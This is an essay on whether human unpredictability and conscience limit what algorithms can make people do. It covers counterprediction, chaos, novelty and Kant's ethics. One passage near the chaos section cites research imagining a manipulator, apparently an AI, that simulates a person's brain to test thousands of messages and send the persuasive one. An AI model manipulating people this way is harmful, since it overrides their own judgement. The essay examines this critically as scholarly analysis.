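# Whether human unpredictability and conscience limit what algorithms can make people do

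## What is being claimed, and the distinctions it depends on

Algorithmic control is the use of computer systems to influence what people do, for example by choosing what they see, what they pay or what an institution offers them. Some hold that this control can never be complete, either because nobody can fully predict human behaviour or because conscience leads people to refuse what they judge wrong. Others reply that a system can push people towards an outcome without predicting their behaviour in detail, and that persuasion or pressure can overcome conscience. The dispute is older than computers, but companies now sell predictions of human behaviour, and some of their executives make large claims for them.

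In October 2026 Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments and armed forces, told an interviewer that AI can predict people's behaviour and perhaps the thoughts they are about to have. Karp wants controls on such prediction at home but not in war, where he thinks restraint would leave the United States behind its adversaries, as NDTV Profit reported in *Palantir CEO's AI Warning*. He added that an organisation could keep to the letter of the law and still destroy its spirit, according to The News International's *Can AI predict people's thoughts?* An opinion piece, Eurasia Review's *When AI Predicts Your Future, It Can Help Make That Future Happen*, cautioned that these remarks do not demonstrate an ability to read minds. A month later Karp told the journalist Walter Isaacson that companies that hold all the data will control what people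 think or greatly influence it, as the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *Palantir CEO'su Karp'a göre verileri kontrol eden şirketler insanların düşüncelerini de kontrol edebilir*. Much of the dispute depends on the difference between controlling what people think and greatly influencing it.

Investors have funded a similar idea. Simile, a start-up with roots at Stanford University, builds simulated people from interviews, purchase records and behavioural experiments. On its website, the company promises a model that "predicts human behaviour in any situation, at any scale", as quoted in Mint's *AI startup raises $100 million for a model to predict human behaviour*. By July 2026 it had raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to Dina's *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (2026).

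The common reply is that people are too free for algorithms to control what they do. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz gives a version of it in *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*. She argues that predictions about people are never facts, since the future does not exist yet, and that a system trained on the past can only project the past forward. But Véliz also thinks that freedom needs protecting. She treats rising accuracy as a symptom of control, and gives the extreme case of a prisoner, whose whereabouts tomorrow anyone can predict. In a passage from her book *Prophecy*, quoted by the University of Texas teaching programme Ethics Unwrapped, she argues that the wish to predict people's lives feeds the wish to watch them, and so to control them.

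The description that people will escape whatever anyone builds is easy to confuse with the demand that societies leave people room to escape. Véliz and the Eurasia Review piece mostly make the demand. Someone can accept the demand while fearing that the description is false. Only the description, if true, sets a limit on what algorithms can make people do, and its defenders have two quite different arguments for it.

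### The two arguments

The argument from unpredictability has this form:

1. Controlling what people do requires predicting what they will do.
2. Nobody can predict what people will do.
3. Therefore nobody can control what people do.

The argument from conscience needs no claim about prediction:

1. Some acts require moral assent: they happen only if the person who performs them judges them right, or at least permissible.
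2. No outside party can manufacture that assent.
3. Therefore no outside party can make people perform those acts.

Both arguments are valid, in the logician's sense that anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. The premises are another matter.

The argument from unpredictability depends on what "predict" means. If it means foreseeing every act with certainty, premise 2 is very hard to deny, but premise 1 looks false, because teachers, advertisers and generals get people to do things without such foresight. If it means doing somewhat better than guessing, premise 1 becomes more plausible, but premise 2 is plainly false, because anyone can predict that most of this morning's commuters will take the same train tomorrow. A defender needs a single meaning that makes both premises true. The best candidate is probably narrow. To make a particular person do a particular thing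 on a particular occasion, a controller may need to know how that person would respond to each thing the controller might try, and that may be more than anyone can know.

Conscience, in the other argument, means a person's own judgement that an act is right or wrong, together with that judgement's power to move or restrain them. Premise 1 covers fewer acts than it might seem to, because many acts, such as buying chocolate, take no moral assent. For many people, informing on a neighbour or firing on a crowd does. Premise 2 depends on what "manufacture" means. An honest argument can change someone's mind about what is right, and few would call that control, so the claim has to be that flattery, repetition, threats or a false picture of the facts produce only compliance and never the real judgement. That may be true, but a controller who wants the deed may not care about the difference, and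 the argument then depends on whether the deed can happen without the judgement. Premise 2 is also open to a more direct doubt. According to Banner and Backbone's newsletter article *The 'Philosopher' Who Chose Sides*, Karp's own doctoral dissertation dealt partly with how a speaker wins a crowd through form rather than argument. If the crowd's assent is real, speakers have long been manufacturing it, and premise 2 is false.

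The arguments can fail separately because firmness of conscience and unpredictability are different traits. A pharmacist who has refused for thirty years to sell opioids without a prescription is predictable but hard to sway, while someone who decides everything on a whim may well do whatever a stranger suggests. The podcast The AI North Brief presents a related objection from a critic named Kolkeberg to an "entropy button" that would inject randomness into a person's life to protect their autonomy. Kolkeberg regards the button as another form of psychological steering. On this view, freedom is the capacity to reinterpret who one is and what counts as a good life, a capacity that a random number generator lacks.

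### A shop that moves a shelf

Suppose 1,000 people walk into a shop each day and 50 of them buy a chocolate bar, but the shopkeeper can't predict which 50.

Prediction means stating in advance what a person or group will do, with a measurable rate of success. That rate means little without a comparison. If 95 in 100 customers leave without buying, a shopkeeper who predicts that nobody will buy is right 95% of the time but can't tell which customers will buy. Simile's chief executive, Joon Park, said on Bloomberg Television that the company had predicted eight out of ten questions on a corporate earnings call, Mint reported. Financial analysts ask about sales and profit margins on most such calls, so a list of stock questions would also predict some of them. Simile's result shows skill only to the extent that it beats such a list.

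The shopkeeper can still predict the total. If the customers decide independently, the day's sales will fall between about 36 and 64 bars on roughly 19 days out of 20. This is the difference between individual predictability, how well anyone can predict one person's act, and aggregate predictability, how well anyone can predict the average or the distribution of acts in a group. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who has invested in Simile, had the aggregate in mind when he asked, in a post quoted in Observer's *Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy Back a New A.I. Use Case* (2026), "Why simulate one ‘person’ when you could try to simulate a population?"

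Now the shopkeeper moves the chocolate from the back wall to a shelf beside the till, and sales rise to 80 bars a day. This is steering, which means acting on people or their surroundings to make a chosen outcome more likely, whether or not anyone predicted their behaviour. Here, steering increased sales while making each customer's choice slightly harder to predict. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is, and a fair coin toss has one bit. If nothing else is known about a customer, the entropy of their choice rises from about 0.29 bits to about 0.40, because an 8 per cent chance of buying is closer to even than a 5 per cent chance.

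Even with the new shelf, 920 of the 1,000 people walk past without buying. The shop still benefits from the 30 extra sales, but a method that works on 3 people in 100 is of little use to a blackmailer who needs one named official to sign one document. So the example counts against the argument from unpredictability only if "control" means shifting the odds across many people. It leaves the argument open if "control" means determining what one person does.

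The shopkeeper could have discovered that the till was the best place by trying the shelf in four spots for a week each, counting the sales and keeping the best spot. This is using feedback, which means observing what people did and adjusting the next action accordingly. A shopkeeper who keeps doing this is an optimiser, meaning any system, human or machine, that searches for the actions that best raise a chosen measure, such as clicks, sales or obedience. A website can run the same kind of search over far more layouts than a shop can. It can also run a separate search for each returning visitor, and so begin to steer individuals.

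CVS Health, an American pharmacy chain, has been testing Simile's service to help decide which items to stock and display, according to Mint. Park separates prediction from steering. He said in an interview for Latent Space's *Simulation* that most decision-makers want to shape the future, and that hearing their sales will collapse in two quarters doesn't help them unless they also learn what to do about it now. Simile therefore runs randomised controlled trials, experiments that vary one thing while holding the rest equal, to learn what causes people to choose differently. A defender of the argument from unpredictability can fairly answer that a forecast of what people would do if the shelf moved is still a forecast. That answer covers planned steering, but it applies much less well to the shopkeeper who tries four spots and counts the results.

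### Why people are hard to predict

At least five things stand in a predictor's way.

- Data may be missing, because nobody has recorded enough about the person, or because the situation is too new for any record to exist.
- Chance may enter, so that the same person in the same circumstances could act in more than one way.
- Chaos may be at work, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow so fast that long-range prediction fails, even if nothing happens by chance.
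- People react to predictions, and someone who hears a forecast about their own conduct may set out to defeat it or may fall in with it.
- People have new ideas, and nobody can describe tomorrow's invention or joke in full today without already having thought of it.

Several of these usually operate together. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* sets out the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that so many interwoven factors shape a human life that much of it is unpredictable in practice. In *Predicting human behaviour*, which builds on a talk by the researcher Dokyun Lee, Stafford argues that the deepest problem is novelty. A model that has seen how people behave in known situations can recall those cases and fill in the gaps between them. Forecasts would be most valuable outside that range, where nobody has the data to check whether the model works. People also change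 with experience and differ from one another, so old observations are a poor guide to new cases. The point is sound, though novelty comes in degrees, and a new flavour of crisps reveals less about the limits of prediction than a revolution does. Véliz's example is the American sitcom *Seinfeld*, which test audiences thought weak but which went on to change what audiences found funny.

More data helps with only some of these obstacles. It fills gaps in the record and somewhat extends how far ahead chaotic systems can be forecast, but it does nothing about real chance. Reactions depend on who learns of the forecast. Before their 1971 fight Muhammad Ali predicted an easy win over Joe Frazier, and by Véliz's account the boast drove Frazier to fight harder and win. A forecaster who keeps quiet avoids that problem, and also avoids counter-prediction, in which people do the opposite of whatever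 they are told they will do. The reaction can also come from someone other than the person whose conduct is forecast. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical company whose model forecasts that an employee will resign. Her managers stop training and promoting her, and she leaves. This is a performative prediction, one that changes the behaviour it predicts because people or institutions act on it, and here the change makes the forecast come true.

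### Determinism, predictability and controllability

Being determined, being predictable and being controllable are three different properties. Even if people's acts are not fixed in advance, it therefore does not follow that no machine could predict or direct them, though defenders of human freedom often argue that it does.

A world is deterministic if its state at one time, together with the laws of nature, leaves only one possible future, regardless of what any observer knows. Whether something is predictable depends on who is predicting it and on the data, computing power and time they have. Something is controllable by an agent who can act on it to bring about a chosen outcome.

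Ordinary cases show that a system can be deterministic, predictable or controllable without being all three. The physical laws governing weather may well be deterministic, but no forecaster can say how much rain will fall in Paris on a given afternoon next year. Astronomers can time an eclipse decades ahead but can't move it. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees without predicting who will open the window. A casino earns a steady margin from a roulette wheel even if every spin is pure chance, because the owner sets the payouts. The casino is the most relevant case here because, even if human choices turned out to be undetermined, an optimiser could still get steady results from a population by setting the incentives, as the owner does with gamblers.

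Philosophers have long argued over how determinism relates to prediction. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held that God foreknows human acts without making them unfree, which amounts to perfect prediction without control. In the twentieth, Karl Popper argued that no physical system can completely predict itself. As Takacs explains in a paper on free will, Popper drew on Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. Popper concluded that the universe as a whole is not deterministic. Takacs notes that most authors draw only the weaker conclusion that determinism is not the same as complete predictability. That conclusion is safer, since a world could have a single fixed future that nothing inside it could predict. Both conclusions leave open whether one person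 can push another towards an outcome.

Control can also come before predictability, as with Véliz's prisoner, and it can even follow from a bad prediction. American courts widely use algorithms to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and the scores affect the length of sentences, as the privacy blog TeachPrivacy describes. A judge who lengthens a sentence because of a high score determines where the defendant will spend the extra years, even if the score was wrong. However, a pollster who finds a better sample can forecast an election more accurately without changing any votes, so Véliz goes too far in treating any gain in accuracy about people as a sign that somebody is determining what they do.

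### The questions that divide the positions

Premise 2 of the argument from unpredictability depends on how predictable people are. The answer may differ between one person and a crowd, or between tomorrow and the next decade. Karp and Sunstein disagree about it, and the measured success rates of predictions are a better way to judge who is right than intuitions about freedom.

The shop example suggests that steering people requires little prediction when the aim is to change a total. It is less clear how far this applies to steering a single person. A mathematical bound limits what a controller can achieve without information about the thing it acts on.

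Those who argue that conscience limits what algorithms can make people do can point to people who refused even when they suffered greatly for it. Their opponents can point to the many who went along, and to methods that never require anyone to face the moral question openly. Experiments and history can show how often people refuse, and under what kinds of pressure.

Some think that a conscious mind can do things that no mechanism could do or model. Others hold that conscious experience has no effect on behaviour, in which case it could hardly protect anyone from being steered by an algorithm.

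Human unpredictability may decline over time. *We May Lose Our Human Unpredictability* (2025), an expert's essay from Imagining the Digital Future, links algorithms that dictate the terms of engagement to an erosion of freedom and authenticity. If living with such systems makes people easier to predict, premise 2 could be true of people today and less true of their children.

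## The case that people cannot be fully predicted

The argument from unpredictability requires behaviour that no forecaster could foresee, however much data they had. Philosophers and scientists have offered three arguments that such behaviour exists. The first relies on people who defy forecasts, the second on tiny causes with large effects, and the third on ideas that nobody has had yet.

### Doing the opposite

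A forecast can fail because the person it concerns finds out about it. The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gives the example of an insurance agent who looks at a driver's record and refuses to cover him. The driver sees that the agent expects him to crash, takes more care, and doesn't crash. Such cases had never troubled psychologists much, since they could keep their forecasts secret. Scriven wanted to prove the stronger claim that in some situations nobody can make a correct forecast, even in secret.

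He imagines a predictor and a chooser who meet three conditions:

1. The chooser has at least two options, is able to take any of them, and chooses rationally.
2. The chooser cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any difference between the options. Someone who would pay a pound extra to have tea rather than coffee, but five pounds to defeat a forecast, qualifies.
3. The chooser knows everything on which the predictor bases the forecast, and has the time and means to work out what follows from it before choosing.

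Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the chooser will take tea. The chooser has the same information and works out that the predictor expects tea. Defeating the forecast matters more to the chooser than tea does, so the chooser takes coffee. The forecast is then false, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning applies to a forecast of coffee. The predictor's information must therefore imply either a false forecast or none.

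A sceptic might say that this assumes its conclusion, because a person would have to do as forecast if the predictor really knew everything about them. Scriven answers with an experiment on himself. A predictor guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns the other way. A predictor who knew everything would also have to say left or right, so each guess has one chance in two of matching what that predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024. Since Scriven defied all ten, he has almost certainly defied at least one prediction that an all-knowing predictor would have made.

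Outside philosophy, condition 3 is the hardest to meet. Customers can't see the data a company uses to score them, and they can't run its model. Scriven foresaw this objection and argues that what one observer can learn, another can learn too, so the chooser can hire observers of their own. He adds that a predictor who acts on secret knowledge tends to reveal it, because the other side notices that its moves are being anticipated. He concludes that a predictor with good secret data should save it for an occasion when the gain is very large. That advice is sound for a general, but a shop that uses private data to choose which advertisement a customer sees reveals much less, and few customers would hire an analyst to find out what the shop expects of them. Condition 2 fails as well, because most customers would not give up even a small purchase they wanted just to prove the shop wrong.

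A person without the predictor's data can still choose between two options by tossing a coin, which leaves the predictor a one-in-two chance of being right. This works only if the person follows the coin, because people's own attempts to act randomly can still be predictable.

### Who finishes calculating first

David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson soon found a gap in the proof. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, they argue that the predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had the means to do the job properly. The predictor must therefore be able to finish calculating, and so must the chooser, who otherwise never learns which forecast to defy. But to forecast the chooser, the predictor has to work through the chooser's reasoning, which is itself an attempt to work through the predictor's, so the more computing one of them does, the more the other has to do.

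Suppose, as a simple case, that the predictor and the chooser each need one more hour of computing time than the other has in order to finish. If the predictor has ten hours and the chooser has eight, the predictor finishes, the chooser runs out of time, and the forecast comes true. If the chooser has twelve hours instead, the chooser finishes and the predictor can only guess. They cannot both finish, because each would need at least an hour more than the other.

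The proof assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it. They think an ambiguity makes it easy to miss. For any chooser there could be a predictor with enough computing time, and for any predictor there could be a chooser with enough, but it doesn't follow that the two members of any single pair could both have enough time against each other. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't fix the proof, because a predictor with unlimited time would keep up with the chooser and neither would ever stop.

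They do accept that for any given predictor, some possible chooser will defeat it, but they reject Scriven's stronger claim that some possible chooser would defeat every predictor. The difference matters for the dispute about algorithms because a contest between predictor and chooser favours whichever has more computing power, and a customer rarely has more than a large company.

### A machine with two buttons

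Computing faster does not help a predictor that has to reveal its forecast to the system it is predicting, because the system can respond after it receives the forecast. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, imagines a box that takes in a prediction of whether its red or green light will come on, and then turns on the other one.

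This is easy to check in a version with two buttons, RED and GREEN. The forecaster announces a forecast by pressing one of them, and the wiring lights the lamp of the other colour. In the secret version, the forecaster seals the forecast in an envelope and a colleague presses a button, with the forecaster knowing beforehand which one it will be.

| Forecast | Button | Lamp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
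| Red, announced | RED | Green | Wrong |
| Green, announced | GREEN | Red | Wrong |
| Green, in the envelope | RED, pressed by the colleague | Green | Right |
| Red, in the envelope | GREEN, pressed by the colleague | Red | Right |

If red is 0, green is 1 and the announced forecast is P, the lamp always shows 1 − P. A correct announcement would need P = 1 − P, which makes P one half, and no button stands for one half. The forecaster therefore can't announce correctly even with the full wiring diagram, although the same diagram makes the forecast right every time if it is sealed in the envelope.

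The box is also easy to control, since pressing RED lights the green lamp. People who always do the opposite of what others expect can be controlled the same way, at least until they notice that the forecasts are insincere. Scriven's chooser is harder to predict than the box because the chooser can work out what is in the envelope, and keeping a forecast secret protects it only if the person it concerns can't reconstruct it.

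Philosophers agree that the announced forecast fails but disagree about why. In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the state of every particle, and could therefore foresee everything. The failure is puzzling because, if the box obeys deterministic laws, such an intelligence should be able to say which lamp will light.

Part of the answer comes from Rummens and Cuypers, who revived the puzzle in 2010. They distinguish an embedded predictor, which is part of the world it predicts, from an external one, which observes that world from outside. An embedded predictor's forecast is a physical event, and the box works by using that event's effects. An external predictor could foresee both the mistaken announcement and the lamp that follows it, because its own forecast affects nothing. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox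 of Predictability*, agrees that the distinction is crucial but thinks it does not explain what stops an embedded predictor from knowing everything that Laplace's intelligence knew.

Ismael argues that the prediction fails because no predictor inside the world could know enough. A list of past events determines the future only if it is complete, and a predictor could collect facts forever without learning that there were no more. Relativity adds to the difficulty, because influences too distant for their light to have reached the predictor can still arrive in time to affect the lamp. Dorst replies that the predictor could guess that its list was complete. If the guess were right, the predictor would have everything the calculation required, and the box would still make the announcement false.

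Dorst prefers an explanation based on Humeanism, the philosophical view that laws of nature summarise everything that ever happens rather than causing it. The true laws therefore summarise the lamp's response too, so a forecaster who knew the past, calculated correctly and still got the lamp wrong must have had the wrong laws. Dorst concedes that this explanation works only on the substantial assumption that facts about the future don't exist yet.

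According to Dorst, Gijsbers argued in 2021 that Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem bears on the solution. The halting problem in computer science is to write a program that can tell whether any other program, with any input, will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved that no such program is possible. If there were one, a programmer could write a second program that runs this checker on the second program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker predicts that the second program will stop, it runs for ever, and if the checker predicts that it will run for ever, it stops. The checker is wrong either way, just as the forecaster is wrong whichever button they press.

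Turing proved that no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop, but programmers can still tell that many programs will. Similarly, a forecaster who can't be right about everyone in all circumstances may still be right about most people most of the time. Scriven points out that a programmer could easily make a computer defy forecasts, so doing so doesn't take any special human faculty.

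### Announcing odds, and forecasting crowds

Scriven thinks that people can defy a prediction even if the forecaster announces odds instead of a single outcome. If told that they will choose tea 70 per cent of the time, they can choose it 30 per cent of the time. His rule of swapping the two percentages fails at 50 per cent, because the swap changes nothing, but a person could still defy that forecast by choosing tea 90 per cent of the time.

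A published forecast of how a crowd will behave can sometimes be accurate. Scriven discusses the social scientist Herbert Simon's result that a pollster can allow for the effect of publication. Suppose 60 per cent of voters support a candidate, but the candidate loses half a point of support for every point the published forecast is above 50. A forecast of 60 then produces a vote of 55, but a forecast of 56⅔ lowers support by 3⅓ points, to exactly 56⅔.

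Simon's method works when voters' reactions change smoothly with the published figure. Scriven objects that their reactions may jump. If a candidate would get 60% of the vote, but publishing any figure above 50% reduces that to 48%, then no published figure can be correct, because figures above 50% produce a vote of 48% and all others produce 60%. A pollster could still predict the 60% correctly by keeping the prediction private.

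### Pinball and the brain

Chaos would limit forecasts even if nobody wanted to defeat them. Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence, uses a simplified pinball table as an example. Three disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, stand in a triangle with gaps of 5 centimetres between them. The ball rolls without friction and bounces perfectly, and the player tries to keep it among the disks for as long as possible.

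If two shots travel in the same direction a tiny distance *d* apart, they hit the curved edge of a disk where the surface faces in slightly different directions. These directions differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*, where *R* is the disk's radius. The bounce doubles this difference, so the two paths leave at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other. After crossing the gap *L* to the next disk, they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart. With *L* = 5 and *R* = 2, that is five times the original distance, and each further bounce multiplies the distance by at least five again.

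Heninger starts with an error of a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom. Each bounce multiplies the error by five, so after 12 bounces it has grown about 244 million times, to 2.4 centimetres. That is slightly more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of a disk would miss it. No instrument can reduce the initial error further without making the ball's speed less certain, so Heninger concludes that even an unlimited intelligence couldn't predict the ball's path beyond about 12 bounces. A millionfold gain in precision, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, would extend the forecast by fewer than nine bounces.

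*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that simulations of the atmosphere can usefully predict the weather for about ten days, after which the historical averages for a place give better forecasts. But a planner who deals with people may be able to avoid chaotic details, much as skilled pinball players score mostly by hitting the ball up ramps where its motion is regular.

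It is less clear how far people resemble pinballs. *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023), which draws largely on a 2003 review of laboratory work, finds evidence of both chaotic and regular behaviour at every scale from single nerve cells to societies. In one network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty about the cells' state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds, so an error would grow a thousandfold within a tenth of a second. The retinas of salamanders and people responded in time with a slowly flashing light, but their response became chaotic above about 15 flashes a second.

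The evidence for chaos in whole brains is weaker. Recordings from electrodes on the scalp show clear chaos during epileptic seizures, when uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal activity show chaos or only noise. They also haven't settled whether the brain amplifies events at the scale of atoms, where quantum chance enters, or whether those events average out at some level in between.

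Even proof that brain cells behave chaotically would not show that a person's choices are chaotic. The part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell normally fires chaotically, but the firing settles into a regular pattern when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned. Something similar may happen when a woman is asked her name. Nobody could predict the order in which her neurons will fire over the next few seconds, but anyone who knows her can predict her answer. AI Impacts rejects as clearly false the claim that chaos makes all human behaviour unpredictable. It argues that some aspects of behaviour are impossible to predict, but doesn't establish which ones.

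A forecaster can still predict how often each outcome will occur in a simple chaotic system, as with a city's climate records. Heninger and Johnson warn that in more complicated ones, these frequencies can themselves change unpredictably. If brains are like that, odds based on someone's past behaviour could go out of date without warning, so a forecaster would have to keep checking them.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion page from AI Impacts, argues that chaos in the brain may make people harder to manipulate than some fear. A manipulator with a perfect simulation of someone's brain could try thousands of messages on it and send the one that worked. But in whatever respects the brain is chaotic, the simulation would stop matching the original within about a second, so the best forecasts of people may remain rules of thumb. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine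 could plan a long chain of one person's reactions in advance. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a manipulator could use rules of thumb on many people with a modest success rate.

### Ideas that nobody has had yet

Karl Popper, who argued that no physical system can completely predict itself, also had an argument about history. His target was what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which scholars can foretell its course. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*, quotes his claim in the 1957 preface to have refuted this belief "for strictly logical reasons". The argument runs:

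1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Mises Wire calls the second premise, that people can't predict how their knowledge will grow, the key step in Popper's argument. Popper supports it by arguing that people can't know today what they will discover only tomorrow, because if they did, they would have discovered it today.

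The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates this in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981) with an imagined Stone Age conversation. One speaker predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the speaker describes the rim, the spokes and the axle. The speaker has now invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody can invent it later as predicted.

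People can still forecast a good deal about inventions they can't yet describe. A drug company can't describe a molecule that none of its chemists has thought of, but it can estimate from its record how many of the drugs it's testing will reach the market. Novelty also depends on who is forecasting. A teacher can often predict what a pupil will discover next week, because the teacher discovered it years ago, and a company that has kept an invention secret can plan for its competitors' surprise.

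Popper accepted that economists and others can predict what will happen under stated conditions. He ruled out only forecasts of history, so far as history depends on new knowledge. A forecast of next month's sales depends on new knowledge much less than a forecast of the next century does. Mises Wire mentions the objection that Karl Marx, one of Popper's main targets, described tendencies that might not prevail, in which case Popper's argument doesn't apply to him.

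Besides radical invention, MacIntyre identifies three other sources of unpredictability. First, people who have not yet made up their minds can't predict their own decisions. An observer may be able to predict them, but can't predict the observer's own future decisions, some of which will affect the people being observed. Second, people try to anticipate and mislead one another, as players do in a game, and they often play several games at once without agreed rules. Third, trivial accidents can change great events, as when a commander has a cold on the day of a battle. The blog post *Alasdair MacIntyre* (2021) describes a talk he gave on the subject in 1972.

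MacIntyre thinks that much of life is still predictable, because people keep to timetables and because statistics reveal regularities, such as a rise in colds each winter, even where nobody understands the causes. In his view, a meaningful life requires both predictability and unpredictability. People can't carry out long projects unless others are fairly predictable, and they can't belong to themselves, rather than to other people's projects, unless they are partly unpredictable. Managers and officials claim an expertise in controlling people that would require reliable laws of behaviour. Social scientists have found no such laws, so MacIntyre regards much of that expertise as theatre. This serious version of the argument from unpredictability counts against managers who claim to apply a science of behaviour, but not against those who work by trial and error, like the shopkeeper with the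 chocolate.

Erinakis (2020), in *What Makes Free Will Free*, applies the argument from novelty to single acts, arguing that nobody could predict an act that no one has ever done or imagined. This is a reply to John Stuart Mill, who held that anyone who knew a person's motives, character and circumstances thoroughly could predict that person's conduct as surely as a physical event. People who knew everything about the first abstract painter might have predicted many paintings, but not an abstract one. Another example is Medea, who in Greek legend kills her children to take revenge on her husband. If she had really lived and been the first to do this, no one could have expected it.

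Both examples depend on the assumption that nobody could imagine an act without precedent. But Jules Verne imagined a flight to the Moon about a century before anyone made one. Erinakis also accepts that once somebody has performed such an act, forecasters may be able to predict the next one. That leaves very few acts unpredictable, though some, like the first abstract painting, matter a great deal.

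### The piano key

In Dostoevsky's 1864 novel *Notes from Underground*, a bitter, nameless narrator, usually called the underground man, protests against the idea that people can be predicted. He argues with imaginary gentlemen who believe that science will discover everyone's true interests, and that people will then follow them. They look forward to tables that list human actions in advance, like tables of logarithms. The underground man answers that people would deliberately do something stupid and harmful to prove that they are not piano keys, which sound whenever somebody presses them. He says that if the gentlemen claim they can calculate this too, a man would go mad on purpose to win the argument.

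His serious point is that the gentlemen's list of human interests omits people's desire to choose for themselves. Some people want this more than comfort or safety, so a forecaster who assumes that everyone pursues comfort and safety will sometimes be badly wrong. Like Scriven's chooser, he wants to defeat the forecast, but he is willing to accept any loss to do so.

However, a forecaster need not assume that people are sensible. An acquaintance who had watched the underground man for a month would expect him to spoil a pleasant dinner, and would probably be right, because spite is one of his most regular traits. Going mad on purpose would defeat the tables only if he knew their predictions. He refuses in order to defend his independence, not out of conscience, and he might refuse to do a kind act as readily as a cruel one if he thought somebody had calculated it.

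### What a forecaster can still do

The arguments limit what Scriven's insurance agent can predict. Because of counter-prediction, the agent can't be certain what a driver will do if the driver learns or works out the forecast and cares most about proving it wrong. If chaos affects driving, the agent can't name, years ahead, the day of a crash that depends on a moment's inattention. And nobody can describe the accidents people will have in vehicles no one has thought of yet.

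The agent can still discover that drivers with one kind of record crash four times as often as drivers with another, charge the riskier drivers more, and make a profit. These odds apply to individuals as well as to the whole group, and they are useful even though the agent is often wrong about a particular driver. The agent has to check them from time to time, and they are safest to rely on when the drivers don't know them.

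Nobody can therefore predict with certainty what people will do, forecast their behavior in detail far ahead, or make a prediction that is sure to hold after it is announced to someone determined to defeat it. It is still possible to estimate usefully how likely people are to do something. The three arguments matter more when a controller needs one particular person to do one particular thing, especially if that person knows what the controller expects. But they show only that the controller can fail, and how often that happens has to be measured.

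## The case that conscience cannot be optimised

A controller may know exactly what someone will do and still be unable to change it. The argument from conscience is about such cases and starts from moral agency, the capacity to act on moral reasons and be answerable for doing so. An optimiser usually changes what people do by changing what they stand to gain or lose. According to the argument, such changes have no effect on someone who is acting on a moral judgement.

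### Kant on acts that nobody can buy

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) compares two reasons for not lying. One person tells the truth to protect a good reputation. Another tells the truth because lying is wrong, and would do so even if a lie brought no disgrace. An optimiser can change what the first person does by guaranteeing that nobody will discover the lie. The same guarantee gives the second person no reason to lie, because their honesty never depended on the risk of discovery.

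Kant calls a will autonomous if it gives itself the law it acts on, and heteronomous if the law comes from something it wants. This is stricter than the everyday meaning of autonomy. People who do whatever they feel like are heteronomous in Kant's sense, and anyone who can change their desires can change what they do. An autonomous will acts only on principles that the person could also want everyone to follow, so its law isn't arbitrary. Kant argues that someone short of money who considers making a promise they don't mean to keep can't want everyone in need to do the same, because nobody would then believe such promises.

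Suppose someone is about to break a promise and an optimiser pays them to keep it. They keep it for the money, so a higher bid from someone else would persuade them to break it. The payment has produced the right behaviour but not an act from duty, and a larger payment would only strengthen the same kind of reason. Kant argues similarly in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797) that other people can force him to do things that serve their purposes, but can't force him to make those purposes his own.

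Kant grants that other causes could produce the effects of a dutiful act without a rational will. His argument therefore implies a limit on an optimiser's control only when a person is already acting from duty and the optimiser wants them to stop.

### Judgement without rules

If conscience followed a formula, an optimiser could learn it and look for acts that technically satisfy it. The philosophers John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy deny that moral judgement follows a formula.

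McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes kindness as a sensitivity, rather like perception, to what a situation requires. A kind person has to notice when someone will be upset, but also when this matters less than somebody's rights. McDowell argues that however carefully people write down their moral outlook as rules, cases will turn up in which applying the rules mechanically strikes them as wrong, even though they haven't changed their minds.

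McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that judgement without rules need not be arbitrary. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. Nothing the pupil wrote before 1,000 ruled this out. People confidently expect one another to write 1,002 because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. If even arithmetic depends on such a shared sense, depending on one does not make moral judgement arbitrary.

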